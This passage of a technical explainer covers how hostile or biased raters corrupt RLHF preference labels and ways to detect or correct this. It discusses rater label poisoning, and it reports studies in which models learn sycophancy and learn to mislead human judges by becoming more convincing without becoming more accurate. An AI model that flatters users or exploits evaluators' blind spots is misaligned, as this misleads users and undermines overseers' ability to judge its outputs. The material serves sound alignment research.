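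Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) start from this ambiguity in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. They assume that a known fraction of the data is honest and make no assumptions about the rest. Under suitable conditions, an algorithm can use this data to produce a short list of answers that contains a good one, though it can't always tell which one is right. The length of the list depends on the honest fraction and not on the size of the dataset. A small set of trusted examples is then enough to identify the right entry, because there are only a few candidates to choose from.

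The same three authors had applied a similar idea to hostile raters in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016). In their setting, many people rate the quality of many items. An unknown minority is honest, and the others may answer in any way and may coordinate. A manager, who can check a few items personally, wants to select almost all the good items while keeping the share of bad ones below a chosen limit.

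They prove that the manager's work and each rater's work don't have to grow with the number of raters. Apart from logarithmic factors, the manager's work also doesn't depend on the honest share, but each rater's work does. Cutting the honest share from 40% to 20% multiplies the number of ratings required from each person by eight. Halving the permitted share of bad items multiplies the manager's work by four and each rater's by 16. These bounds leave out constant factors, so they show how the work grows but can't be used to calculate how many labels to buy.

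Neither result covers language-model training directly. Both assume that honest raters judge the same underlying quality, but honest people often disagree about which response is better. The trusted labels also have to cover comparisons on which the candidate reward models disagree. If an impostor's reward model differs from the honest one on only 2% of comparisons, a random trusted set needs 250 comparisons to include five disputed ones on average. The developer could instead train the candidate models first, find the comparisons on which they disagree, and have trusted staff label those. A handful of these labels can be enough to choose between two candidates, as with the mirror-image solutions described earlier.

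The developer should choose which ordinary comparisons to check only after the raters have finished, so that raters can't tell which answers will be checked. This helps against raters who earn trust first and poison labels later. Hidden test questions are less secure because they stop working once hostile raters can recognise them and answer only those honestly.

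## Errors that raters share

Honest raters who share a bias can push a model in one direction without any contact, whereas hostile raters have to coordinate to do so. Most defences flag raters or labels that differ from the rest, so under a shared bias they may flag the raters who are right.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

Suppose the log-odds that rater k prefers response A to response B have three parts:

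log-odds = [r(A) − r(B)] + b × [f(A) − f(B)] + eₖ

The first part is the true margin. In the second, f is a feature such as length, and b is the credit that all raters give it beyond what it adds to quality. The last part, eₖ, is the rater's individual error, which averages zero across raters.

Suppose A is better by a margin of 1, B is longer by one unit, and b, the weight raters give to each unit of length, is 1.5. A typical rater's log-odds of picking A are 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which means picking A only 38% of the time. Adding more such raters makes the majority less accurate. A majority of 11 picks A 20% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so less than 1% of the time.

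Individual errors also cancel in a reward model as labels accumulate, and the learned reward approaches r + b × f. Large individual errors shrink the margins, as random flips do, but they don't change which response gets the higher reward if they are symmetric around zero.

Reliability weights can't help if everyone has the same bias. Training fits the weighted share of labels for A, where pₖ is the probability that rater k picks A:

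share for A = Σ wₖpₖ / Σ wₖ

If every pₖ is 0.38, the share is 0.38 for any set of non-negative weights. Negative weights would fix this comparison by reversing its labels, but they would also reverse the labels on the many comparisons that the raters get right.

An ensemble doesn't reveal the bias either, because each member learns roughly the same r + b × f. With 1,000 labels on comparisons like this one, the fitted margin has a standard deviation of about 0.07 across bootstrap replicates. Nearly all the fitted margins would fall between −0.65 and −0.35, while the true margin is 1. More data only narrows the range around the wrong value. Splitting the data by rater confines a hostile account's labels to one subset, but a bias that raters share remains in every subset.

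Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this result for flattery. In their analysis, the user has expressed a false belief, and each response either endorses or corrects it. For each prompt, they average the log-odds that raters prefer an endorsing response to a correcting one. If labels are unlimited and the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours endorsement on average exactly when the average log-odds are positive. If the fit is only approximate, the average log-odds must exceed a bound that depends on the fitting error.

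Endorsing a false belief can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than correcting it, because the learned reward depends on how strong each preference is. Suppose a model can endorse the belief in ten equally likely ways and correct it in one. Raters prefer each of nine endorsements to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth only 1% of the time. Endorsement wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the learned reward is, on average, slightly higher for correction.

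Policy training then amplifies any bias in the reward. If the starting model endorses the false belief 30% of the time and endorsing it scores one point higher than not endorsing it, the rate rises to 54% at a penalty strength of τ = 1 and to 76% at τ = 0.5.

### When agreement scores punish the better raters

Giving more weight to any raters who don't share the bias would help, but agreement scores can give them less. Suppose ten raters judge the same comparisons, and the better response is the shorter one in 20% of them (the "conflicts"). Seven raters favour long answers and are right on only 20% of the conflicts. The other three are experts and are right on 90% of the conflicts. Each of the ten raters is right on 90% of the remaining comparisons.

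The developer has no answer key, so they score each rater by agreement with the consensus. If the consensus is right on the ordinary comparisons and wrong on the conflicts, the experts score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the others score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88. Their true accuracies are 0.90 and 0.76, so the scores rank the two groups in the wrong order.

The table shows what the model learns about the conflicts under different weights. The edge is twice the score minus one, as before.

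| Weights | Experts' share of the weight | Weight behind the better response | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30% | 41% | −0.36 |
| Edge, from agreement | 21% | 35% | −0.62 |
| Edge, from true accuracy | 40% | 48% | −0.09 |
| Log-odds, from true accuracy | 45% | 51% | 0.06 |
| Edge, from true accuracy on conflicts only, negative weights set to zero | 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

Weighting raters by agreement moves the model further from the truth than weighting them equally. Even knowing each rater's overall accuracy exactly barely helps, because the seven raters are good on most comparisons and so earn substantial weight. That weight also applies to the conflicts, where they are usually wrong.

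The assumption about the consensus is a little pessimistic, since a real vote of ten would pick the better response on about 23% of conflicts if a coin toss settled ties. Measured against that vote, the experts score 0.78 and the others 0.87, so the experts are still wrongly ranked lower. Further rounds of Dawid-Skene don't correct the ranking. If the developer weights the votes by the log-odds of these scores, the new consensus is right on only about 12% of conflicts. In the earlier example with three raters, repeated rounds shifted trust toward the best rater, but only because the other two made their mistakes independently.

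### Flattery in preference data

The best-measured bias that raters share concerns agreement with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to grade responses in three preference datasets. The model rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its judgments of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items.

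The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | Anthropic-HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

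Overall, raters have a modest preference for the more agreeable response. In many comparisons both responses were equally agreeable. In the rest, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in Anthropic-HH and in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers. Some of that preference is appropriate, because agreeing with a valid claim is usually right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

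The bias in the last row, towards agreeing with moral claims that the grader judged invalid, is harder to justify. Raters in Chatbot Arena strongly favoured such agreement, while those in Community Alignment leaned slightly against it. Because the bias varies so much between datasets, it can't be a fixed trait of human judgment. The three datasets differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the variation.

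Reward models trained on human preferences show the same tendency. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, sampling more answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions they had answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. All five became significantly sycophantic when the user suggested an answer, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest.

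### Length, confident tone and answers that raters cannot check

Evidence on length is mixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave reward models trained on Anthropic-HH four extra features: length, toxicity, signs of refusal, and similarity to the prompt. The models got better at separating preferred from rejected responses, improving from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But each feature, including length, had only a weak effect alone, and combinations mattered more.

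The link between length and preference is stronger in some medical data. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared pairwise preferences between clinical answers with scores on a safety rubric. Preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to have lower safety-critical scores. Model raters also rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking for one set of medical questions, and up to 3 places in longer conversations. The researchers compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and adjusted for which model wrote them. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so bias may account for only part of these gains.

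A confident tone can hide mistakes. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning, some containing errors, and varied how certain the wording sounded. Confident wording lowered the log-odds of detecting an error by 0.49, which would reduce a 50% detection rate to 38%, but it did not change people's agreement with the conclusions or their trust in them. People also don't always prefer the style that helps them most. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), the Oracle style of advice improved accuracy most but ranked only in the middle for preference. The most popular style, which offered an alternative framing, produced no accuracy gain that remained significant after statistical correction. Both results describe errors that many raters could share, though neither directly measures a bias in reward-model training.

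The most serious shared errors may arise when nobody in the pool can check an answer in the time available. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged whether models' answers were correct, before and after the models had trained on a reward for human approval:

| Task and reward | Human error before RLHF | Human error after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, reward trained for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
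| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. In the first row, people ended up wrong more often than right, so labels based on their judgments would tend to train a reward model in the wrong direction. The formula above treats the bias b as fixed, but it can grow from one round of data collection to the next, because a policy that learns which mistakes raters miss will produce more of them.

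### Inconsistent and strained raters

In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave lower harm scores, which suggests that their inconsistency was not just random error. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much each rater's scores varied within a topic with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. This measure had a correlation of −0.65 with a rater's average harm score. In one extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

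The earlier figure of 18.6% for majority verdicts that flip when inconsistent raters are removed needs correcting. The paper's appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as 150 prompts, each scored by the same 100 raters, so 17 prompts is 11.3%. The published figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. But only the first count measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters, and the simulation removed half the pool rather than a few bad raters.

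The less consistent half of the raters score differently from the more consistent half, but this difference doesn't establish which half is closer to the truth. The less consistent raters may overlook harm, or the more consistent ones may apply a strict rule too broadly.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful or distressing work can also cause shared errors by changing what raters reward. For example, they may find an intensely validating reply more attractive. The paper presents a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for testing them, but no data. It acknowledges that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less from people who compare responses. Strain could carry over if the same workers do both jobs.

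Their argument starts from the average over states. If raters are as often in a state that pushes one way as in a state that pushes the other, the effect is close to extra noise. If one state is persistently more common, its influence survives in the average, even when each rater's state is independent of everyone else's. Suppose raters pick the more soothing of two responses 40% of the time when rested and 80% of the time when strained. If 30% of labels come from strained raters, the soothing response gets:

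0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 52%

The reward model then prefers it, although rested raters do not.

If working conditions also make raters' errors correlated, extra raters add less information. By the standard formula, n raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters provide as much as about nine independent ones. To test for rater-state shift, a developer would need records of when each person worked and what they had seen beforehand, which public datasets rarely include.

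### Errors and differences in values

In the example with three experts, the minority was right by assumption, but the same pattern of labels could come from a minority with different preferences. Suppose 20 of 100 raters prefer blunt answers and 80 prefer gentle ones. The two groups disagree on 30% of comparisons and agree on the other 70%, and each rater follows their group's preference 90% of the time.

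If the developer uses the majority's preference as the standard, the larger group scores 0.90 and the smaller one scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Edge weights cut the smaller group's share of influence from 20% to 9%, although its members made no more mistakes than the larger group's. A method that scored raters only on the disputed comparisons would give the smaller group no weight.

The labels alone can't show whether a minority of raters knows more, wants something different or misread the instructions. Someone can check a disputed drug dose, but there is no correct answer to how blunt an assistant should be, so the developer has to decide whose preferences count. Li and colleagues found that features of the prompt explained about 27% of the variation in harm ratings. Raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the model allowed traits to act in combination, and people who had experienced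 more online toxicity gave higher ratings. An effect that is small across all prompts can still matter to a group that is consistently outvoted.

Giving every rater equal weight doesn't solve the problem either. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies algorithms that see which response won but not who judged it. It proves that when the population contains two raters with different rewards, no such algorithm can always recover the average reward, even with unlimited labels. The algorithm's error can be arbitrarily large.

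For example, suppose two raters each supply half the labels for a pair of responses, and response A wins 60% of them. Both raters might prefer A by a margin of 0.41, which is then also the average. Or one might pick A only 20% of the time, a margin of −1.39, while the other picks it almost always. The second rater's margin could be 10 or 100, making the average 4.3 or 49.3. A wins about 60% of the labels in all three cases, so that percentage doesn't determine the average margin.

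With rater identifiers and enough labels from each rater, a developer could tell the first case from the other two. Margins of 10 and 100 would still look alike, because raters with either margin pick A nearly every time. A majority can also favour the response with the lower average reward, as when two raters' mild preferences outvote a third rater's strong one. Treating the third rater's labels as errors would strengthen that result.

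### Checked answers

For questions that have a correct answer, the most direct remedy is to have someone check a sample, which must include conflicts. In the expert example, a random sample of 50 comparisons would include about ten conflicts. That might be enough to reveal a problem, but as the table showed, weighting raters by their overall accuracy on that sample would still leave the model roughly undecided on conflicts.

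Checked answers are more useful for measuring the bias itself. Suppose the longer response is better on every ordinary comparison in the example, and that true margins and length differences have the same typical size on ordinary comparisons and conflicts. The raters as a group pick the better response on 90% of the ordinary comparisons, for log-odds of 2.20, and on 41% of conflicts, for log-odds of −0.36. If m is the true margin and b the bias:

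m + b = 2.20 and m − b = −0.36

This gives m = 0.92 and b = 1.28. Removing the bias leaves a margin of 0.92 in favour of the better response on both kinds of comparison. The developer can do this without knowing which raters are the experts. With 100 checked conflicts, the standard error on the 41% is about 5 points.

The checkers must be able to catch errors that the raters could not. A second vote by similar people would reproduce the bias, and so might a model judge that also scores long answers higher. For clinical answers, checking means testing each one against medical evidence, which costs much more than asking which response someone prefers. This remedy isn't available when even specialists can't verify an answer.

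### Modelling the bias as a covariate

Without checked answers, a developer might add length to the reward model as a separate term, fit both together, and drop the length term before training the policy. But the labels determine only the total effect of length. Adding 0.5 × length to the reward and subtracting 0.5 from the length term's coefficient, b, leaves every prediction unchanged, so the developer has to assume how much length truly matters. If the developer assumed that it doesn't matter at all, the reward model would penalise answers that are longer because they are more complete.

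The data may also contain few cases where length and quality conflict. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two outputs was also the better one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The researchers later generated weaker outputs that were longer than the excellent ones and asked 12 of the original raters to judge the pairs again, collecting 300 judgments. They caution that this still doesn't isolate length, because the longer versions may contain more useful analysis and generating them may have changed their quality in other ways.

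Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token from its reward. Average results over four runs at each setting were:

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
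| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a test using only those would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models then score the lack of hedging as confidence. They also found that in eight models' responses to people who were at fault in a personal dispute, answers endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery too, although flattery did not change significantly in their training runs.

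Ordinary tests on a fixed set of responses provably can't reliably show whether correcting a reward for a bias that raters share has worked. A successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical scores, even if the testers know the true reward, because the outcome also depends on the policy that the developer starts from. The remedy is to train or select responses with the corrected reward and then measure several features of the output, including length, confidence and flattery, though this test covers only the features that the developer measures. In a review of 30 published works, none reported enough evidence to confirm that a correction had worked.

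Other corrections also require someone to identify the bias. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps flattery from rising above its level in the starting model. If the reward favours every response that agrees with the user by one point, the penalty is one point. Applying it requires a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and a policy may learn during training to produce responses that the detector misclassifies. They did not test the penalty in training.

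*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from a list of named behaviours, each with its own coefficient. The labels came from a language model following a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted coefficient for sycophancy was positive. Requiring undesirable behaviours to have coefficients of zero or below can prevent this. A short list also makes the reward model less able to learn biases that nobody named, but it can still learn them through listed behaviours that correlate with them.

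### Expertise by topic and a different mix of raters

Scoring raters separately by topic worked best in the expert example, but only because the "topic" was the set of conflicts and the scores came from correct answers. If the data were divided into medicine, law and cooking, each score would average over conflicts and ordinary comparisons, so the biased raters would keep most of their weight. Narrow categories also leave few labels for scoring each rater. A rater with 67 labels, the median in Community Alignment, would have judged about 13 conflicts. If that rater were right on 20% of them, the score would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

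Scoring raters by topic against the consensus is worse than not scoring them. On conflicts, the experts match the assumed consensus 10% of the time, while the others match it 80% of the time. A method that can reverse labels would treat the experts as hostile and reverse their correct labels. With edge weights, the share of weight behind the better response would fall from 41% to 16%.

Recruiting raters with different biases changes the data instead of the weights. In the first example, biased raters picked the better response 38% of the time, and unbiased raters would pick it 73% of the time. With equal weights, the reward model learns the right order once more than 35% of the labels come from unbiased raters. Raters with the opposite bias help even more. If half the raters favour length by 1.5 and half favour brevity by 1.5, they pick the better response 38% and 92% of the time, for an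 average of 65%. The order is still right, but the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.62. Models trained on separate groups would also disagree on these comparisons, and that disagreement would be a warning that the ensemble didn't provide before.

The weak preference for flattery in Community Alignment suggests that the choice of raters and instructions can affect the biases in the labels. But people from different countries may still all like long answers, so a varied pool doesn't guarantee that raters' biases will differ. The developer has to measure each group's bias, preferably on checked answers, and then avoid agreement weights that would restore the majority's influence.

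Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that people reward agreement more when they judge replies to their own prompts, because they are more likely to share any mistaken belief the prompt expresses. If they are right, having different people write the prompts and judge the replies would reduce flattery, and the ordinary chatbot users whom Cai and Li studied would be a risky source of labels on factual disputes.

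Model judges are cheap enough to add to any pool, but a developer who adds ten that share a bias already in the pool adds ten more votes for the same error. The judges in the medical study rewarded length, and the judge that followed a constitution still rewarded flattery.
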